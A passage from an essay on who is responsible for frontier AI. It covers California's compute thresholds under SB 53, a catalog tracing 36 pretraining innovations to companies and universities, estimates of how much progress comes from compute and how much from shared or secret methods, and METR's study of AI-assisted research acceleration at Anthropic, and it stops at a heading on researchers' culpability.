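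Training compute is still a good way for regulators to rule out developers they don't need to cover, because hardly anyone outside the industry could run 10²⁵ operations. It is getting worse as a way to identify every dangerous model. For now it probably still identifies most of the right companies, because one large training run is enough to include a company and the leaders keep making large runs. A better rule would use compute, capability or spending to decide which companies to cover, then apply its duties to all of a company's strongest models, including unreleased ones. SB 53 has a procedure for making such a change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

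### Figures that would settle the count

Developers could settle much of this by disclosing a few numbers, most usefully the compute in each company's largest training run, with reinforcement learning and synthetic data listed separately. Readers could then see who is above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ without guessing from benchmark scores. Anthropic's disclosure is a start, but readers can't tell from "most" and "under 10²⁶" how many models are above 10²⁶ or how far below it the others are.

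Outsiders would also need to know when each company's best internal model, released or not, first reached a given score. They currently can't tell a company that is privately six months ahead from one that is a week ahead. An independent tester could check the dates using questions that no developer has seen, which would also show whether followers are four months behind or ten.

A regular test of how much computation a competent outsider needs to reproduce the previous year's best model would also help. A government could pay a team to try, with a fixed budget and only published methods. If the team succeeded with 10²⁴ operations, dozens of organizations would soon be able to do the same. If it failed even with ten times as many, the frontier labs would have a larger advantage than the price of catching up suggests.

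## Who invented the techniques inside frontier models

A team that tries to reproduce last year's best model will depend on methods that other people have published. One argument for holding the whole field responsible for frontier AI is that it supplied those methods, so it matters who invented them. Outsiders can't check whose methods went into closed models. But Meta and DeepSeek have described in detail how they trained some of their open-weight models, so outsiders can trace many of the methods in those models to the people who invented them.

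### A catalog of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and the earlier models they grew out of. It includes only innovations that the developers used or cited as the inspiration for something they used. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, compiled the list to study whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' computing power, but it is also useful for tracing who invented the techniques.

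For each innovation, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and recorded the speed of the hardware. For nine of the 36, the number of operations was negligible. Most of these nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a short test is enough to show that they work. About half of the 36 would have been possible if a law had limited researchers to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in one server. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on bigger models, so the total compute used was higher. Even so, a well-equipped university group could probably have developed many of these inventions.

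Six of them give an idea of the range.

Byte-pair encoding cuts text into tokens. It starts with single characters, joins the pair of neighbors that occurs most often into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. Common words end up as one token, while a rarer word such as "lower" might become "low" and "er". Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced the method to neural translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). They did the work at the University of Edinburgh, in cooperation with Samsung's research institute in Poland. Translation programs then typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with words outside it.

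Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) developed the Transformer at Google and described it in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each token, the Transformer computes how relevant other tokens are and takes a weighted average of their information. Earlier networks had to read a passage one word after another, but a Transformer can process all of it at once during training. One of the eight authors listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation but did the work at Google.

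AdamW is a rule for adjusting parameters during training. It is a version of the popular rule Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. Many training rules include weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every step and can help a model cope with new data. Common software scaled the decay by Adam's step sizes, so some parameters shrank less than they should have. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), at the University of Freiburg, fixed this in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* by applying the decay separately.

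RMSNorm divides the numbers inside a network by their root mean square, which stops them from growing or shrinking too much between layers. An older method also subtracted their average, but Zhang and Sennrich found this step unnecessary in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). They worked at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich with an EU grant and computers at Cambridge, and Zhang had a scholarship from the Chinese company Baidu.

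ZeRO, from Microsoft, saves memory when many chips train one model. It divides the parameters and the records needed to update them among the chips, which exchange what they need, so no chip has to keep a full copy.

FlashAttention speeds up the Transformer's weighted averages. Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo presented the method in *FlashAttention* (2022). A chip has a small, fast memory and a large, slower one. The standard method uses the slower one to store a table of every token's weight for every other token, which has L² entries for a passage of L tokens. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles inside the fast memory and gets the same answer, but the memory it needs grows only in proportion to L. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the main software for training and running models now includes FlashAttention.

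### Counting companies and universities

Universities produced four of these six, which makes the six a misleading sample of the 36 innovations. Barnett labels each of the 36 as industrial or academic but gives no totals. His labels add up to 29 from companies and seven from universities.

| Kind of innovation | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 7 | 1 |
| Data and tokens | 2 | 2 |
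| Cheaper or faster computation | 5 | 2 |
| Scaling laws (how to divide compute between a larger model and more data) | 2 | 0 |
| Training across many chips | 8 | 1 |
| Training procedure | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The other three university innovations are a way to divide work within a chip, a way to divide a long passage among chips, and the practice of saving the best data for the end of training.

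Dividing the papers between companies and universities hides joint work, which *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found has become more common since about 2017. At least five of the 36 papers have authors from both. One is the Transformer paper. Another is LLM.int8(), a way to run large models with less precise numbers, whose first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. ZeRO-Offload has authors at Microsoft and the University of California, Merced, and a 2021 Nvidia paper on training with thousands of chips has co-authors at Stanford. The catalog counts the paper on saving the best data for last as academic, but some of its authors worked for Apple and Toyota. Counting these five as mixed leaves at most 25 papers from companies alone and at most six from universities alone.

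The count for companies also includes some that aren't frontier labs. Going by the affiliations on the papers, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI account for 18 of the 36 innovations. The other half came from universities, Nvidia, Microsoft and smaller companies such as the British chipmaker Graphcore and China's Zhuiyi Technology, which invented the method both models use to keep track of word order. OpenAI has one innovation on the list and Anthropic has none, probably because they publish little about pretraining.

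People outside the frontier labs supplied about half of the known techniques in these two models, and the labs published the rest. This is good evidence that the methods came from the field as a whole, including the labs, but weak evidence that they came from university researchers.

### How far back to go

The answer changes if one also asks where the inventors got their ideas. Google's Transformer relies on attention, which *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) had introduced three years earlier. Cho and Bengio were at the Université de Montréal, and Bahdanau listed Jacobs University Bremen as his affiliation.

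The neural translation programs they wanted to improve squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and then wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences came out badly. Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate list for every word in the original, and had the program compute a new weighted average of those lists before writing each word of the translation:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

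Here hⱼ is the list for word j of the original, αᵢⱼ is the weight that word gets when the program writes word i of the translation, and the weights for each i add up to 1. When their program translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put the most weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and then "European".

Vaswani and colleagues also used a weighted average:

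Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying Q by K gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists in K, keeps the scores from getting too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The formula then uses these weights to average the lists in V. The Montreal program had computed its scores with a small extra network, which was slower. Google's team made a bigger change by building the whole design on attention and dropping the part that read words in order. They also used byte-pair encoding from Edinburgh, dropout from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, and residual connections from Microsoft.

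The earlier work behind these techniques came partly from outside universities. The Montreal group was improving on two designs from earlier in 2014, one of its own and one from Google. Byte-pair encoding adapts a file-compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994.

This helps explain why Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* seems to conflict with the catalog when it claims that academic researchers invented nearly all of the core technologies. The claim is plausible for basic ideas such as neural networks, but not for the 36 innovations. As a university institute arguing for more public money, Stanford HAI also has a reason to prefer the longer history. There is no obviously correct place to stop tracing a technique's origins, and going back far enough would mean including the inventors of calculus. Stopping at the method that developers used, as Barnett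 mostly did, is the most practical rule, though it gives Montreal no credit for the Transformer.

### What the catalog leaves out

Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations cataloged for DeepSeek-V3. Without those five, companies account for 24 of the remaining 31 innovations, or 77 percent instead of 81, so this bias doesn't explain the companies' lead.

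The absence of closed models is a bigger problem. Barnett built the catalog from papers, so it can't include any method that Anthropic invented but never published. Including such methods would raise the labs' share, perhaps by a lot. Also, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are two years old, and leading models may have changed considerably since.

The catalog also covers only pretraining. Much of the recent improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning, and the best-known papers on it come from companies. For the later stages of training, Barnett cites two OpenAI papers on learning from human judgments, and reports on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Dario Amodei co-wrote one of the papers on human judgments in 2020, shortly before he left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. A lab can therefore lose exclusive use of a method when its staff leave, even if it publishes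 nothing.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but kept the training recipe secret. DeepSeek published a recipe for R1 the following January. It used a method from an earlier DeepSeek paper, some of whose authors were also at Tsinghua and Peking universities. The model tries the same problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes each attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

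advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a math problem eight times, scoring 1 on two correct attempts and 0 on the other six. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

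In 1992, Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published a basic method for training neural networks by reward. But if we trace credit back only to the method actually used, reinforcement learning for reasoning came mainly from companies, as far as outsiders know. Outsiders can't tell how closely OpenAI's unpublished method resembled DeepSeek's.

### The compute divide

Universities contributed a much larger share of the older techniques in these models. They produced four of the catalog's ten innovations from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since then.

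Rising costs are one likely reason. Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of computation, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. The computing cost of an innovation therefore roughly doubled every year. Six of the seven university innovations took fewer than 10²¹ operations, compared with 12 of the 29 from companies. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because companies also produced two thirds of the innovations below that level. They may have had more people working on large language models.

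*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) documented the same shift in finished models. Among notable models in the top quarter for compute in their period, the share made by academic labs fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams made about 81 percent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

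The divide has not closed since. Universities on their own made hardly any of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. That list isn't limited to models that took a lot of compute, so universities' share of the largest models is probably even smaller. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts the yearly growth of computing capacity at about 18 percent for universities and 78 percent for industry. At those rates, after five years universities would have a little over twice their current capacity, and industry would have about 18 times its own.

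A single academic researcher has far less computing power than a frontier lab. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most models) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up an operations center for a national AI research resource. Anthropic spends about that much on computing power and infrastructure every eight hours, judging by its third-quarter bill, although the grant is for organizing the resource and not for all of its chips.

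Academics have responded by studying models that companies have already trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Judging by the senior author, 4,851 of the papers came from academic groups and 1,425 from industry. The papers used Meta's Llama models most often, and accepted papers reported a median of four GPUs. Pretraining was the subject of 13.3 percent of the papers, compared with 48.7 percent for running models and 36.1 percent for training them further. A catalog limited to pretraining therefore covers the area where academics are now least active, and might miss a larger contribution elsewhere.

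Research done on a few chips can still be influential. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the 20 percent with the most powerful GPUs had 84 to 90 percent of the total computing capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. But citations are a poor measure of what ends up in frontier models, because academics may cite a paper hundreds of times without any lab using it.

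Companies also seem to be contributing less to the open literature. According to Stanford HAI, they wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, although these lists can change as newer papers collect citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding at top AI conferences rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020, and then slipped. If universities can afford fewer of the relevant experiments and companies publish fewer of their results, the wider field will contribute less to new frontier models, and the argument that it supplied the methods will be weaker for next year's models than for GPT-4.

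### What closed labs could disclose

Statistical methods can't identify who invented secret techniques. Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tries to separate the effects of shared and proprietary techniques, but such an estimate only measures how much secret techniques help a model.

A lab could provide the answer without giving away its recipes by listing the techniques that matter most to its latest model, sorting them by who published them, and releasing only the totals. The categories would be universities, other companies, the lab itself, joint papers, and unpublished techniques. Outside evaluators with the employee-like access that Amodei has proposed could check the list. This would be important because the lab might exaggerate its originality to investors, or play it down after an accident.

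The evaluators would also need to know when the lab first used each technique. If a lab had been using a method since March and a university group published the same idea in June, the lab did not get the method from the group, even though the group's paper is the only public record. For secret techniques, the evaluators should ask which published work the inventors started from, and whether someone hired from a university or another lab brought the idea with them.

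Labs could start by disclosing the techniques behind old models, which have fewer secrets worth protecting. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and rival models surpassed it long ago. A full list of the techniques used in GPT-4 would show whether a closed lab invented more of its own methods than the catalog of open models suggests.

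## How much shared techniques matter beside computing power and trade secrets

Even a complete list of the techniques in GPT-4 would not show how much each one mattered, because a single technique could account for most of the model's performance.

Frontier models have improved because of more training compute, better shared techniques, and techniques that labs developed and kept secret. The labs buy the compute themselves, so the rest of the field contributes only through the shared techniques. Estimates of how much those techniques matter differ widely. In February 2026, three researchers at MIT attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

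### An estimate from 809 models

The MIT researchers, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they recorded the training compute, the developer, the release date and the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score from the other three:

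log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for lucky guesses. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model from 50 percent, where the log-odds is 0, to about 69 percent.

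The period effect measures shared progress. With the same compute and developer, models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score.

The developer effect covers whatever a company consistently does better than others, such as preparing its data or engineering its training runs. The rest is specific to a single model.

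The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By the estimates in the data, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute. Compute and methods multiply each other, so the way to compare them is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 3.70

log₁₀ 7.5 ≈ 0.88

3.70 / (3.70 + 0.88) ≈ 0.81

Leaving out developer effects, compute therefore accounts for about 81 percent of the growth and shared progress for about 19 percent. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, so counting all three lowers compute's share to 74 percent. The researchers' own figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from a slightly different calculation, which breaks down each model's performance rather than the growth between two models. In that calculation,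 compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

Shared techniques helped small models much more. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 percent. The compute needed for such a model fell about 50-fold over the period, with shared and proprietary techniques contributing roughly equally. By this evidence, published methods have done more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones. That may not reassure people worried about misuse, since a criminal may need only cheap access to last year's abilities.

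The factor of 7.5 is uncertain. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the models were versions of 211 base models, so the average model in the study is very different from a frontier model. The results also vary widely among narrower groups. The coefficients imply a factor of only about 2.2 for shared progress among the 122 models from major developers, but about 51 among the larger half of those models. Compute would account for most of the sum in both cases, 91 percent in the first and 68 percent in the second, but the share from shared techniques could be less than a tenth or nearly a third.

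Proprietary techniques are even harder to measure. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets matter most to this question, there is too little data to establish any advantage over small developers.

### Two big changes and many small ones

A regression can't identify which methods made the difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small Transformer, swapped one component for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well.

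Most of the components each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the Transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Their explanation for the gap between 7.9 and 22,000 is that some techniques help more as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

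To test the idea, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. If the trend continued to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold.

They found one other change that matters more at larger scales. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger network and more training data. In 2020 an OpenAI paper by Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger network. In 2022 DeepMind published a correction, named Chinchilla after its accompanying model, which recommended increasing both in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, for example, a developer would train a network ten times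 as big on ten times as much text. The correction makes little difference for a small model, but by 2023 it improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold.

Everything else they counted came to about 2.6-fold, and the three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The Transformer and Chinchilla together therefore supply

(log₁₀ 352 + log₁₀ 3.7) / log₁₀ 3,360 ≈ 3.12 / 3.53 ≈ 88 percent

of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Company labs published both.

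This leaves very little for the thousands of smaller contributions. If a thousand papers had shared equally in the remaining factor of 2.6, each would have made training about 0.1 percent more efficient. The actual contributions were unequal, and a few came close to a factor of two, but the typical methods paper probably had no measurable effect on the efficiency of a frontier model.

However, counting operations misses much of what small contributions do. FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. RMSNorm saves little compute but makes training less likely to fail. Methods for dividing a model among many chips make the largest runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't test better data or anything after 2023. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. But even if small contributions made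 up the whole difference, the two big changes would still supply about 72 percent.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate extrapolates a long way from tiny models, so a small error in the LSTM's trend makes a large difference by 2023. The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact percentage, because the two changes still account for more than half of the total when the gap between the two trends is 25 percent larger or smaller.

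If these results are right, the developers with the most compute also gain the most from other people's research. For someone training with 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new methods might help about as much as a 20-fold increase in computing power, less than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law would have delivered over the same time. For a frontier lab, the same methods help as much as an increase of thousands of times. A university group that publishes a technique of this kind may therefore gain almost nothing from it, while a frontier lab that reads the paper gains a great deal. The group may not realize how much the technique helps at larger scale, because it can look useless on the few chips the group has.

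### Kaplan's disagreement

Kaplan and McCandlish both think outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took, and Kaplan knows the actual amounts. McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, as IT之家 reported, and added that progress could speed up even if training runs stop growing. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in late November 2026, still describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

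One possible explanation is that they describe different years. The MIT data end in March 2025 and those of Gundlach and colleagues in 2023, and progress has changed since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. For pretraining, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) shows how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' errors, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. It would be surprising if compute alone had caused this, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out without knowing how much compute each model used.

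Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, may also explain part of the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because the data didn't include the compute these models use while answering. When they included the ten, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Including that estimate in the earlier calculation raises the gain from methods from 7.5-fold to 75-fold and lowers compute's share from 81 to 66 percent.

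But reasoning also uses a lot of compute when the model answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning and the compute for answering within the same few months, which makes it hard to say which caused the acceleration. Progress didn't accelerate on one of the four measures Epoch AI examined, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

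The outside estimates of compute could be wrong. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 took much less, the regression attributes to compute progress that came from better methods.

There is a hint of this in the results. Relative to the equation's predictions, GPT-4.5 did worse than Llama 2 70B by 1.3 in log-odds. Overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would have this effect. If that were the only cause, the true figure would be about 44 times lower, and compute's share of the sum would fall from 81 to 70 percent. But GPT-4.5 may instead have been inefficient, or extra compute may help less once a model is already good at the exam. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from the website,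 compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. Bad estimates probably inflate compute's share, but they aren't the reason compute is the main source. Kaplan's remark about overestimates concerned Claude, and it might not be true of OpenAI's models.

Finally, the two sides may not be counting the same things as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of a lab whose chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. When the lab buys more chips, the figure drops to 40 percent because the chips spend longer waiting for one another, and its engineers then find a way to get back to 60. The lab may think it has improved its methods 1.5-fold, while an outsider sees only that it has more chips and uses them as well as before. The essay is by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models,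 but the problem it describes is real. Better data causes a similar problem, since Kaplan may well count it as algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their total.

One estimate, based on many benchmarks rather than a single exam or a lab's private figures, falls between the two sides. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for putting benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The method makes no assumptions about how ability grows with time or compute. It yields an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about sixfold a year, which is faster than older estimates but broadly consistent with them. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. By these two figures, methods account for slightly more than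 half of the progress.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain from methods | Gain from compute | Methods' share, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, major developers' models | 2.2× | 5,000× | 9% |
| Regression, all 809 models | 7.5× | 5,000× | 19% |
| Regression, major developers' larger models | 51× | 5,000× | 32% |
| All 809 models, with tenfold added for reasoning | 75× | 5,000× | 34% |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× a year | 4.1× a year | 56% |
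| Median catch-up rate | 16× a year | 4.1× a year | 66% |

The last row uses MIRI's estimate of how quickly compute requirements fall for followers trying to match a result. This estimate probably overstates progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's model. The last two rows count both proprietary and shared techniques.

The evidence best fits the view that compute drove most of the progress at the frontier until about 2024, and that methods have mattered much more since then, at least at Anthropic. But even if Kaplan is entirely right, that doesn't show that the field deserves more of the credit, because the algorithms he has in mind include Anthropic's own secrets.

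### Progress that is secret and automated

METR, the evaluation group, had an unusually good chance to see those secrets when a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

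These numbers are uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and it fell to 1.4-fold when the analysis included other labs' models. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence was confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

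If Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is sincere, the company believes it knows something valuable that its competitors don't. This is some evidence that proprietary techniques matter at the frontier, and Anthropic has nothing obvious to gain by saying so in a footnoted explanation. But it doesn't show how much they matter, because the redacted material might be a training method, a budget, a schedule or a list of failed experiments, any of which could save a rival some time.

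Other people have read the acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab whose researchers get more done will also buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the work researchers can do but their compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 1.46-fold (2^0.55). If the lab also doubles their compute, progress doubles. Counting the extra compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. The exact exponents are debatable, but he is right that METR's finding about compute for training leaves open the question of compute for research.

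The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, then sped up by a similar amount. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could just be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which arrived there later than at OpenAI. That would make shared techniques more important than METR's account suggests, because DeepSeek published a recipe for such training in January 2025. The argument rests on a few noisy data points, and it would not explain why pretraining at OpenAI has also sped up in 2026.

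If METR's account is closer to the truth, the outside field's part in new frontier models is probably shrinking. When Claude works out a better training method on Anthropic's computers and Anthropic keeps it secret, the method didn't come from an outside researcher. The field still contributed indirectly, because Claude learned from its papers, as a textbook's author contributes to what her readers invent. But Anthropic gains more control, because it chose to set Claude to work on the problem, paid for the experiments and knows the result.

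### Why no percentage of progress is a percentage of responsibility

The effects of compute and methods multiply, so the table's 19 percent for shared techniques does not mean that the field bears 19 percent of the responsibility. Both are necessary, because even the best training method produces nothing without compute, and chips are useless to someone who doesn't know how to train a model.

An example in the essay on algorithmic progress shows why it is hard to divide credit among factors that multiply. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. A small program called nanochat can now match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay gives guesses for four factors that multiply to 600: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Without the better data, the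 improvement would have been only 75-fold, a loss of seven eighths. Without the cheaper hardware, it would have been 100-fold, a loss of five sixths. Those two shares already add up to far more than the whole, without counting the other two factors.

Logarithms avoid this by making the shares add up to 100 percent. They are a sensible way to describe growth, but the shares depend on where the growth starts. The Transformer is the largest single contribution to efficiency if the count starts in 2012, and contributes no new technique if it starts in 2019. Gundlach and colleagues show the same dependence on the starting point. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts seems to gain about 63 percent in algorithmic efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing from year to year when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Google's responsibility for a harm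 in 2026 can't depend on which starting year somebody chose.

The inputs also affect each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress on the assumption that spending on compute leads to better algorithms, since researchers need compute to find them. If so, part of the credit given to methods in the table should go to whoever paid for the experiments, and a slowdown in compute would also slow progress in methods.

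Even a perfect measurement would show only causal contribution. We can't tell from compute's share of a benchmark score what the buyer of the compute knew or whether she could have stopped.

The measurements are more useful for forward-looking responsibility, because they show who could slow frontier progress. If progress comes mostly from compute, then labs, chip makers and governments can slow it, but a professor who withholds a paper hardly can. If it comes mostly from published methods, what researchers choose to publish matters a lot more. If it comes mostly from methods that labs discover with their own AI and keep secret, almost no one outside the labs can slow it.

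### Data that would settle the dispute

Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some information. McCandlish admitted that even Anthropic's vague disclosure about its compute would put it at some disadvantage, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures help competitors gauge its position.

The most useful next step would be to add each model's training compute to the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Anyone could then check whether OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2026 because its training runs grew faster. If the runs grew at the old rate, better methods or better data must explain the speedup.

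To test METR's account against Tadepalli's, outsiders need to know how much compute went to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI, and it gives a first snapshot. Explaining the acceleration would also require figures from before it began, going back at least to early 2025.

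None of this would separate shared techniques from proprietary ones, but an experiment could. A lab, or evaluators working inside it, would train models with three recipes: the lab's own from 2023, the best one anyone could assemble today from published work, and the lab's current one. They would compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same score. Suppose the published recipe needs a fifth as much as the old one, and the lab's current recipe needs a quarter as much as the published one. Published work since 2023 would then have cut the compute needed by a factor of 5, and the lab's secrets would have cut it by a further factor of 4.

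The evaluators would have to repeat the comparison with training runs of several sizes, because a technique that looks worthless in a small run may matter a lot in a large one. Davidson also wants companies to publish data on how their algorithms improve, and results at several sizes would be especially valuable. If the published recipe kept pace with the lab's own as the runs got bigger, shared techniques would still be supplying much of what frontier models need. A widening gap would mean that the labs were relying increasingly on what they alone know.

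## Whether supplying a technique makes a researcher answerable for its use

Suppose such an experiment showed that published methods still supply much of what frontier models need. A researcher who had published one of those methods would then have contributed to the models, but it would remain unclear whether she is answerable for what they do. To show that she is, someone would need an argument like this:

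1. Her published work contributed to the harm.
2. She foresaw, or should have foreseen, that other people might use it in a way that causes such harm.
3. She could reasonably have acted differently.
4. No later free choice by someone else breaks the link between her work and the harm.
5. So she is partly answerable for the harm.

The conclusion concerns responsibility for past harm. Even if the argument fails, the researcher might share a duty to make future harm less likely, as she would on Young's model.

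### What counts as contributing

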